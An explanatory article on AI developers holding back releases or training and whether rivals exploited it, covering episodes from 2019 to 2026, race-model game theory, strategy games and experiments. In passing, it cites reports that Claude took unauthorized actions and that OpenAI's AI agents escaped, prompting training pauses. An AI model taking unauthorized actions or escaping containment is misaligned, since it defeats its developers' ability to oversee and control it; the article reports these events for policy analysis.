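# Unilateral restraint by AI developers and whether rivals exploited it

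## What counts as holding back, and what would count as exploiting it

Unilateral restraint in artificial intelligence is a developer's choice to delay or limit a model's release, publication or training when nothing obliges its rivals to do the same. A model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to write text, make images or carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, have each held a model back at least once since 2019. All three compete to build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

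Unilateral restraint matters to AI policy because of what race models imply. In these formal models, developers trade safety against the chance of being first. The models imply that rivals will use the gap a cautious developer leaves, and that the cautious developer will then lose ground or give up its caution. Here, a rival exploits restraint if it makes a gain that it would not have made, or would have made later, had the restrained developer gone ahead. The rival need not intend to exploit the gap or know that it exists.

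### What a developer can hold back

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights can run, alter and share the model, and the developer cannot recall them. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe how OpenAI published the smallest version of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the weights of the larger ones. OpenAI had already described the method, so others could rebuild the model, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that withholding the weights could not stop a motivated group from doing so. In that situation, withholding weights delays rivals, and the length of the delay depends on the replication lag, the time between one developer first having a capability and a rival matching it.

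Whether to give the public access to a model is a separate decision from whether to publish its weights. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can let people use the model over the internet, admit only chosen partners (limited access), or offer no service at all. It can also close the service later. These controls work only while the weights stay private. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights afterwards. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

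Developers can also hold back research. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) breaks a release into parts that a developer can publish or withhold: a runnable system, source code, training data, trained models, a paper in more or less detail, and even the list of harmful uses the researchers have thought of. Withholding research is the hardest form of restraint to interpret because it keeps ideas from competitors as well as from people who would misuse them, so a company protecting the public looks much like one protecting its lead. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) points out that researchers' ordinary practice is often less open than it could be, so full openness is not the natural baseline for judging restraint.

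A developer can also hold back training itself. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, for two weeks on its latest models. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A pause rarely stops all work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

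The difference between an unreleased model and an untrained one matters a lot for the race prediction. A developer can study an unreleased model, use it in-house and release it within days if a rival acts. It can do none of this with a model it has not trained, and it cannot recover the lost weeks by changing its mind.

A developer can time a release by fixing the date in advance, reviewing the risk every couple of months, or waiting for some outside event. It can also use a staged release, moving from smaller to larger versions of a model or from few users to many, with study in between. The standard example is GPT-2, which came out in four sizes over nine months.

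### Who else has to hold back

Anthropic gave a clear example of unilateral restraint in November 2026. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data.) No rival had agreed to wait.

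Coordinated restraint would bind several developers at once, but so far the clearest examples from the leading companies are proposals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff in September 2026 about a voluntary pause together with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes the idea as an agreement among laboratories on how capable superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each step up. Anthropic has asked for something similar, a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic paused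 some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The word "lawful" matters because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to limit what they make.

Conditional restraint takes effect only if rivals hold back too, or ends if they do not. Anthropic once pledged that, whatever anyone else did, it would stop training past a certain level of capability unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped the pledge, and that one executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A more mechanical form of conditional restraint is a plan to withhold a system until someone else reproduces it. Such a plan makes the race prediction harder to test. A developer that releases its model because a rival has caught up may have given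 in to competition, or it may have followed its original plan.

Governments can also order restraint. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Because OpenAI had no choice, the episode is not evidence of whether voluntary caution survives competition. However, the order applied only to OpenAI, so it did not restrain rivals while ChatGPT was closed.

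Developers can hold back at the same time without coordinating. In the late summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that they had paused some training, with no agreement between them. If two close rivals slow down in the same weeks, neither may gain much of a lead, and a finding that neither exploited the other would be weak evidence about what happens when one stops alone.

### Why developers hold back

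OpenAI said it withheld the larger GPT-2 models because it feared misuse, such as fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Anthropic said it kept its first Claude chatbot from the public in 2022 partly because it feared starting a race. Google had commercial interests to consider when it kept its chatbots unreleased before ChatGPT. It risked losing its reputation for reliable answers, and most of its revenue came from advertising, much of it shown beside search results that a chatbot might replace.

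Sometimes a developer delays a model because it is not ready. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said only that the model would come "at some point". His statement doesn't show whether the cause was caution or a disappointing training run, so the delay cannot count as a case of restraint.

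Most real delays have several causes. When Altman raised the idea of a pause in September 2026, heavy use of the new Astra model had left OpenAI short of computing capacity, and the company had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier. A company may give up less by slowing research when paying customers are waiting for the same chips. Later that month, Russian business radio asked outside experts about OpenAI's announced training pause. They doubted that the company would cede time to competitors and suspected a publicity motive (BFM.ru, *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили*). These are suspicions, and neither a shortage of computing capacity nor a wish for publicity rules out a sincere concern for safety.

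Mixed motives weaken a case as evidence in two ways. First, they make it uncertain how much the developer held back. If Anthropic could not have shipped a good Opus 3.5 in 2024, then caution caused no delay and rivals had nothing to exploit. Second, they obscure why the restraint ended. Suppose a company holds back a chatbot to protect its search revenue, then rushes it out when a competitor's chatbot threatens that revenue anyway. From outside, this looks like safety giving way to competition, but the company may have been following its commercial interest the whole time.

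A developer's motive for holding back matters less for judging what a rival gained, because customers who can't get a product from one company go to another whatever the reason. An episode with an unclear motive can therefore be decent evidence about how rivals respond when a product is unavailable, but poor evidence about whether a safety commitment can last.

### Three questions for every episode

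Whether a rival advanced afterwards is easy to answer, and the answer is usually yes. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), as reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), says in its account of Anthropic's delay that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With competitors that close, one of them will release something notable during almost any delay of a few months, whether or not anyone is holding back. A "no" would be more surprising, but it does happen on a small scale. One student who had replicated GPT-2 decided not to publish the result after talking to other researchers.

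Dates are the most useful evidence of whether a rival advanced because of the gap or already had the work under way. Frontier models take months to train, so a rival that releases one three weeks after a competitor's delay cannot have started it in response. The rival could still have brought the launch forward, dropped some testing or won customers it would otherwise have missed. Establishing any of these requires evidence from inside the rival, such as planning documents or later testimony from staff.

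One test of exploitation is whether the restrained developer lost something lasting. A company can absorb the loss of a quarter's revenue and still hold back the next time. A permanent loss of customers, top researchers or its technical lead would be closer to what the race models predict.

Suppose an AI company, Alder, finishes a model in March but holds it until September because it worries about misuse. Its competitor Birch releases an equally capable model in June. The dates alone don't show whether Birch exploited the delay. If Birch began training the previous November and settled on a June launch before Alder decided to wait, it would have released in June anyway, so the delay did not cause its advance. If Birch had instead planned to launch in August and moved to June on hearing that Alder was waiting, the delay would have led it to release two months earlier.

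Sales have to be considered separately. Suppose 1,000 firms buy such a model between June and September, all from Birch because Alder has nothing to sell. If Alder would normally have won six in ten, Birch gained about 600 customers because Alder held back, even though Birch's model did not result from anyone's restraint. If 500 of the 600 move to Alder by the following spring, Alder's lasting loss is 100 customers. Any sales Alder missed between March and June, before Birch had a model to offer, are a cost of its restraint from which no rival benefited.

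### Two biases in the record

Most of what outsiders know about restraint comes from companies that claim credit for it. OpenAI staff led the main report on GPT-2's staged release. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, a claim that only Anthropic's financial records could confirm. OpenAI said its new safeguards in August 2026 came at "great cost". Fortune printed an outside estimate of $4 million to $15 million, but that was for the computing used to investigate the security breach that preceded the pause, not the safeguards.

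Companies may exaggerate their virtue, and they also have a reason to exaggerate how much restraint hurt them. OpenAI and Anthropic both now argue for common rules, and that argument is stronger if holding back alone hurts a company. A company's claim that restraint hurt it therefore needs as much checking as its claim that the restraint was sincere.

The other bias is that the record leaves out delays that companies kept secret. Some delays are known only because the company chose to mention them. Anthropic, for example, disclosed after the fact that it had slowed parts of its model development and testing in 2026. Without that disclosure, outsiders would probably have noticed only a slightly later release.

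It is hard to say in which direction the missing cases bias the evidence. Some may be unannounced delays that did the developer no harm, and leaving them out would make restraint look more dangerous than it is. Others may be plans to hold a model back that executives abandoned within days, after hearing what a competitor was about to launch. Those would be the strongest evidence for the race models, and companies have strong reason not to disclose them.

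### The main episodes, 2019 to 2026

The dates for OpenAI's second training pause come from two news reports, Kahn's (2026) *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* of 26 September and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* of 23 October.

| Date | Developer | Model | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
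| Feb–Nov 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 (text) | Weights of the larger versions | Nine months |
| May 2021–Mar 2023 | Google | LaMDA (chatbot) | General public access | About 22 months |
| Apr–Sep 2022 | OpenAI | DALL-E 2 (images) | Access without a waiting list | Almost six months |
| Summer 2022–Mar 2023 | Anthropic | First Claude (chatbot) | Public access | Roughly half a year or more |
| 2022 | Stability AI | Stable Diffusion (images) | Weights | 12 days, until the leak |
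| Feb–Dec 2024 | OpenAI | Sora (video) | Public access | Almost ten months |
| From Mar 2024 | OpenAI | Voice Engine (speech) | Public access | More than a year |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos models | Public access | Four months |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Latest models intended for release | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks; largest run longer |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | Claude models | Training in some environments | Temporary |
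| Sep–Oct 2026 | OpenAI | Most advanced models | Reinforcement learning | About a month |
| Nov 2026–Jan 2027 | Anthropic | Next model | Pretraining | At least six weeks |

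## What race models predict when one developer holds back

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the foundational race model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Only the winner's precautions then affect the outcome. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

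A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*. Here *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team rates a rival's safe win than its own. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 rates a rival's safe win no better than a disaster.

### How much safety a leader can afford

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*. The rival compares two payoffs. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). If it undercuts the leader, it wins with safety just under *s* − *D* and expects a payoff of just under *s* − *D*. Undercutting therefore pays when

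*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

*D*/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can keep without giving its rival a reason to undercut it. If *D*/*e* is more than 1, the leader can be completely safe. The leader therefore has more room for caution when its lead is longer or enmity is lower.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's limit is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The leader wins, and the risk of disaster is 0.6. The leader expects a payoff of 0.4 and the rival expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The rival could get no more than 0.2 by undercutting, so it stays behind.

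Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. They do not consider a leader that commits to more safety than the equilibrium level, but the outcome can be calculated from their payoffs. Suppose the leader irrevocably commits to a safety level of 0.8. The rival can then win with any level below 0.6. It chooses one just under 0.6, which gives it a payoff of almost 0.6, compared with 0.4 if it lets the leader win. The leader's payoff drops from 0.4 to about 0.3.

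The rival has exploited the leader's restraint, but the risk of disaster has fallen from 0.6 to about 0.4 because the rival wins with more safety than the leader could have maintained in an open race. A developer can therefore be exploited without making the world less safe, so evidence that a cautious company lost ground doesn't show that its caution was bad for anyone else.

The size of the commitment matters a lot. The table uses the same lead and enmity. Where the rival wins, the figures are approximate because the rival stays slightly below the level shown.

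| Leader's safety level | Who wins | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Leader | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | Rival | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | Rival | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | Rival | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | Rival | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A little extra caution is the worst choice here. If the leader commits to a safety level of 0.5, it loses to a rival that is less careful than the leader would have been, and the risk of disaster rises. The commitment makes the world safer only if it exceeds 0.6. At 1.0, the leader loses the race but expects about the same payoff as from winning at 0.4. With a lead of only 0.1, it would gain by giving up the race, because it expects 0.2 from winning at its limit and about 0.45 from committing to full safety.

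I would be misleading to lean on that last result without its assumption.

The rival must know exactly how cautious the leader will be and use all the slack for precautions. A rival that was unsure would cut precautions further to be certain of winning, and one that thought the danger was small might not use any of the slack for safety.

### What changes if the leader can react

If the leader can revise its choice after the rival moves to just under 0.6, it can retake first place by cutting its own safety to slightly below 0.8. This raises its payoff from 0.3 to nearly 0.8. The rival then makes a cut of its own. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet, in which each team gives up a little safety at a time until neither gains by cutting further. In the example, it stops with the leader at 0.4 and the rival at 0.2. The leader's payoff is then back to its original level, and the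 risk of disaster is back to 0.6.

Being able to react therefore protects the leader's position but eliminates the safety gain from holding back. A company that withholds a finished model resembles a leader that can react, while a company that has stopped training is closer to one that has committed to restraint. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and find that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments but not all.

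### Whether one developer's caution lowers the risk

The fall in risk in the worked example depends on assuming that only the winner's precautions count. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that every developer ends up with a usable product and that the least restrained one sets the risk for everybody. A developer that is more careful than its rivals reduces its own chance of winning without reducing the danger, so it would do better to relax its precautions. In equilibrium all developers choose the same level of restraint, and the preferences of the most reckless one determine which levels can last.

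*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly bleak result through a different mechanism. In its model, the catastrophe term is identical in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying. No matter how severe the catastrophe is, it gives no player a reason to wait, and the fear that a rival will move first dominates the decision.

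These models differ from Armstrong and colleagues' mainly in whether one developer's choice can change the probability of disaster. If it can, the disaster does not cancel out of the developer's calculation, and a developer that fears it enough has a selfish reason to hold back alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to two states. Its model keeps the rule that only the winner's safety counts, but allows the harm from a disaster to exceed the value of winning. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, or "pauses", which means continuing more slowly with complete safety.

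Depending on the size of the lead and how bad a disaster would be, both states may race, both may pause, or they may do either according to how far they trust each other. In another case, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the leader pauses, the laggard races, and neither would gain by changing course. In a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale) and a lead of 0.3, their formulas imply that pausing alone cuts the leader's chance of winning from about 95% to 82% and raises the laggard's from 5% to 18%. The risk of disaster falls from 15% to under 3%, because the leader usually still wins and does so safely. The laggard keeps racing unless it thinks a disaster would be almost four times as bad as a safe win would be good.

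Subversion is exploitation by any ordinary standard, yet the leader has no reason to stop pausing. The race models' prediction that a cautious developer must eventually give up its caution does not hold in this case. But this result requires a comfortable lead. The temptation to cut corners is strongest when the two states are nearly level.

### When rivals match restraint

So far in this section, the rival has treated the leader's caution as a chance to get ahead, but it could also respond with caution of its own. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, sets out when that makes sense. By its definition, a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable investment in responsible development, which includes a willingness to delay a release. The company can still compete hard in every other way.

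Four payoffs determine the choice. A company gets *a* if both companies are careful, *b* if it is careful alone, *c* if it cuts corners while the other is careful, and *d* if both cut corners. If it thinks the other will be careful with probability *p*, then being careful pays when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Suppose *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1. Cutting corners then gives a company a higher payoff whatever the other company does. Now suppose customers or courts punish unsafe products, so that *c* falls to 2. Being careful now has the higher expected payoff if the company thinks the other is more likely than not to be careful too. If holding back alone also becomes less damaging, so that *b* rises to 0.5, a chance of just over one in three is enough.

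Companies are therefore more likely to match a rival's restraint when they trust each other more, lose less by being careful alone, and gain less by cheating. Matching is also more likely when mutual care is worth more or mutual carelessness is worse. Askell and colleagues expect close competition to make matching harder, because a company that is nearly level with its rival gains more by not reciprocating. Repeated contact makes matching easier, because companies can build trust early and retaliate later. A company that shows its restraint openly may raise its rivals' trust and so make them more willing to hold back. This is part of the reasoning behind Anthropic's "race to the top".

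Askell and colleagues also doubt that being first is always an advantage. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and see what customers want. Where that is true, a developer loses little by waiting, and its rivals have less reason to hurry.

Whether a rival matches a slowdown can depend on expectations as much as on payoffs. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Danger arises when the leading firm's capability runs ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and mutual restraint are stable, so the same slowdown can succeed or fail depending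 on what the firms expect of each other.

In one example, the leader slows until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. The rival catches up in both cases, so seeing a competitor catch up is not enough to distinguish exploitation from the start of cooperation. The competitor's behavior after drawing level is more informative.

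The theoretical part of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar middle range. Players choose between always being safe and always being unsafe. Only unsafe play is stable when the maximum risk is below about 52%, and only safe play is stable when it is above about 92%. Between those values, either can be stable.

Rivals also have to notice the restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger is high relative to the profit from continuing, one firm's stop leads the other to stop. When firms learn of a stop only after a delay, each would rather stop second. If each also thinks its rival may be the type that never stops, both can race until disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, mutual restraint is harder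 to sustain the longer firms can hide their internal AI models. A company that discloses a slowdown only afterwards gives its rivals no chance to match it.

Rivals may also partly match a developer's restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal companies that each devote half their computing to making models more capable. When one cuts that share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs to 35% rather than speeding up to exploit the gap. With one competitor largely out of the contest, a further head start adds proportionally less to what each remaining company expects to earn. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, and would fall to 6% if all three followed the same rule as the first company.

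These percentages come from illustrative inputs, including the 75%, and are not forecasts. The direction of rivals' response is also fragile. When one company holds back slightly, rivals slow down if the prize for winning is large enough compared with what each company would have anyway, and speed up if it is smaller. Gan's main example is exactly on the boundary between the two. Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again.

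### How quickly a lead runs out

A developer with a lead can spend some of it on caution, and the lead may last longer than its length suggests. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's ideas. When the leader halts, it stops producing new ideas to absorb, and the follower slows as it approaches. In a simplified version, where the follower had been keeping pace, the time it needs to catch up is

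lead × (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*,

where *u* is the follower's progress from absorbed ideas divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If *u* is 3.9, a six-month lead lasts about 12 months. If the follower relies entirely on its own research, six months is all the leader has.

In Gan's fuller calculation, a 12-month pause by the leading country alone reduces the global risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A pause by both countries reduces it to 27%, so the leader's pause provides nearly all the benefit. This differs greatly from the three-company result because the paused country starts ahead, continues its safety research and can resume before the follower passes it. The result also depends on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country finishes. Frontier companies that are only a few months apart would have much less time to pause before a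 rival passed them.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A pause too short for such a rival to catch up may therefore do the leader little harm, though a longer one could lead to the behaviour the leader was trying to avoid.

### Three predictions to test

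The pessimistic models make three predictions that can be tested against real episodes. The models fit those episodes imperfectly because most describe a single race with a finish line, while AI companies compete over one product after another. Less is at stake in delaying a chatbot than in delaying the first system to surpass human experts, so a prediction that fails for the chatbot could still hold for that system.

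One prediction of race models is that rivals close the gap when a developer holds back. Evidence for this could include a rival launching earlier, gaining sales, or moving staff or computing into the contested area. A rival keeping to its existing timetable would be evidence against it, and so would a gap that stayed the same or widened. The strongest evidence against it would be a rival that caught up and then slowed down too.

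Another prediction is that rivals spend less on safety. This should be judged against what the rival would otherwise have done, since a rival can be less careful than the restrained developer and still more careful than it would have been in an open race. In the worked example, the rival ends at almost 0.6, below the leader's 0.8 but well above the 0.2 it reaches under the ratchet. Shortened tests, cancelled reviews or safety staff moved to other work would support the prediction. Unchanged or longer testing, or the rival adopting similar limits, would count against it.

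The remaining prediction is that the restrained developer abandons its restraint. A company that released a model early or loosened its conditions because of a competitor, while its original reason for waiting still applied, would be evidence for this. A company that kept waiting after a rival had released something equivalent, or ended its delay only when it had fixed the problem that caused it, would be evidence against it. Continued restraint is a strong test only when a competitor is close. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity between the teams can stay completely safe without losing the race, so its restraint would be little evidence of how developers act under pressure.

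## Forecasts, games and experiments on delayed release

Company history shows only what followed the choices developers made. Forecasts, role-playing games and experiments let researchers explore what would follow other choices, but few deal with AI developers holding back. The main examples are a forecasting exercise at OpenAI, a long-running strategy game, and a simple race that researchers have run with both people and language models.

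### OpenAI's forecasts before GPT-4

OpenAI finished training its language model GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, which describes the model's risks and safeguards. In it, OpenAI said it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch, partly because of "acceleration risk", the danger that a launch would feed a race in which safety standards fall, bad norms spread and advanced AI arrives sooner.

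It is unclear how much of the wait was restraint. In the launch announcement, which the software developer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, OpenAI credited the six months with its best results so far on factual accuracy and following directions. Those improvements also make a model easier to sell, so OpenAI would probably have spent some of that time on them anyway.

To estimate acceleration risk, OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the model's launch date, publicity and commercialization would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3, the previous major model, had received.

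OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. It said the launch balanced limiting risk, enabling useful applications and learning from use, but did not say how much the forecast had influenced its decision. It also said it had learned from recent launches that keeping quiet does little when anyone can easily try a new capability. The obvious example is ChatGPT, which had become hugely popular since November 2022.

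The forecast seems to contradict the race models because it implies that a launch speeds rivals up and a delay slows them down. A launch shows competitors what is possible and what customers want. In a separate study of GPT-4's international effects, OpenAI similarly expected the main effect to be higher demand for competing products in other countries.

However, a rival can slow down and still gain on the developer that waits. Suppose a rival would have matched GPT-4 in March 2024, a year after its launch. If OpenAI had waited until September 2023, the rival might have felt less pressure and taken until June 2024. It would then have matched GPT-4 three months later than otherwise, but nine months after OpenAI's release instead of twelve. The forecasters were asked about the overall pace, while the race models are mainly about the gap.

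OpenAI did not publish the number of forecasters, the indicators or the size of the predicted effects, so the expected slowdown could have been two weeks or five months. No one can check the prediction, because OpenAI never tried the longer delay. Still, the exercise shows that a leading company had reason to think waiting would slow its rivals. OpenAI also had little motive to invent a forecast that fit so poorly with its own decision.

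### Strategy games: Intelligence Rising

In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators learned from 43 sessions between September 2020 and July 2024. The paper describes itself as the first study to report results from using games to anticipate AI futures.

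Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. Two teams represented the United States and China, and two represented technology companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet or Tencent. Each turn represented two years. In each one, every team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort among projects, including safety research. The teams committed to their choices at the same time and could keep them secret. They competed to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deployed it, a dice roll helped determine whether it was safe.

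In almost every session, the facilitator explicitly gave the team about to deploy the option to delay for safety reasons, but no team took it. The games therefore can't show whether rivals would have exploited a leader's decision to hold back alone at the most dangerous point.

Company teams in the games urged governments to take safety seriously, then either neglected it themselves until the end or tried to get governments to fund or coordinate it so that no company had to carry the burden alone. Agreements to slow down were rare and fragile. When teams made one, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated.

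Pauses earlier in the game, before anyone had reached human-level AI, often led to better outcomes because they left time to check that the technology was safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that such caution may be less realistic. In describing these pauses, they do not distinguish between one team pausing alone and all the teams pausing together.

Two threats that the simple race models leave out also appeared in the games. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events, and it could suddenly wipe out a lead. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. A pause would give thieves more time, but it might calm a rival that feared an imminent deployment.

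Some of the racing came from the game's rules, which the designers set up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. Several teams often reached the final technology on the last turn, when waiting meant ending the game without it, whereas a real company that delays a launch can still release the model later. Each team also rolled separately for safety, and one failure spoiled the outcome for everyone. As in Polborn's model, a team that held back could not remove the danger the others posed.

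The players were unusually well informed. In 25 of the 43 sessions, more than half worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. They knew the risks and still never delayed, but they had nothing real to lose if the dice went against them. The evidence also relies largely on the recollections of the three facilitators, who had filled in record forms for only 17 sessions. The facilitators had also helped to design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the study. The games are useful for finding moves that informed people consider plausible, but they cannot show how often real companies would make them.

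### An experiment with recruited players

Economists have run many experiments on risk-taking in contests, but very few on races in which going faster also builds up danger. The clearest AI example is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which analyses data from 338 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies.

The participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time as the other. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

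A race lasted at least five rounds. From then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which made the average length nine. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and a tie split the prize. The winner, or both players in a tie, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was

maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe.

The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. The table shows the expected payoffs under these rules in a nine-round race when one player always chooses Safe.

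| Rival's choices | Safe player's payoff | Rival's payoff, 10% maximum risk | Rival's payoff, 60% | Rival's payoff, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 8.6 | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 109 | 49 | 12 |

If a player never reacts, a rival can take the whole prize by playing Unsafe for a single round. Even at the highest maximum risk, the rival then has only a 10% chance of a setback. A player who copies the rival's last move is harder to exploit. If the rival goes back to Safe after one Unsafe round, the copier catches up in the next round, unless the race has already ended.

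Participants often chose Unsafe at every level of risk. In the planned comparison, their choices did not differ significantly between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

The rival's last move was the strongest predictor of a player's next choice. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. Players tended to choose Safe after a rival did, which looks more like matching than exploitation. The analysis was exploratory and does not prove that one player's caution caused the other's. A better test would pair participants with a partner instructed to keep choosing Safe.

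The effect in the study's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 25% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. That result was only just statistically significant, and was not significant when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the analysis. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again rose slightly with a larger lead.

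The experiment is relevant to real companies because it shows that competition can make people copy a rival's risky choice even when they bear the risk themselves. It is less informative about catastrophic AI risk, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so participants had no reason to fear a rival's carelessness except that the rival might win the prize. Participants also decided alone, without the boards, customers and regulators that influence a company's decision to delay a model.

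### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 playing records from each of seven language models with 340 human records of the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

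Players with similar averages could respond differently to a rival. The opponent's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. The best predictor was the distance between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the stated level of risk for two of the Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano's behavior had no strong predictor, although its average was close to the human one.

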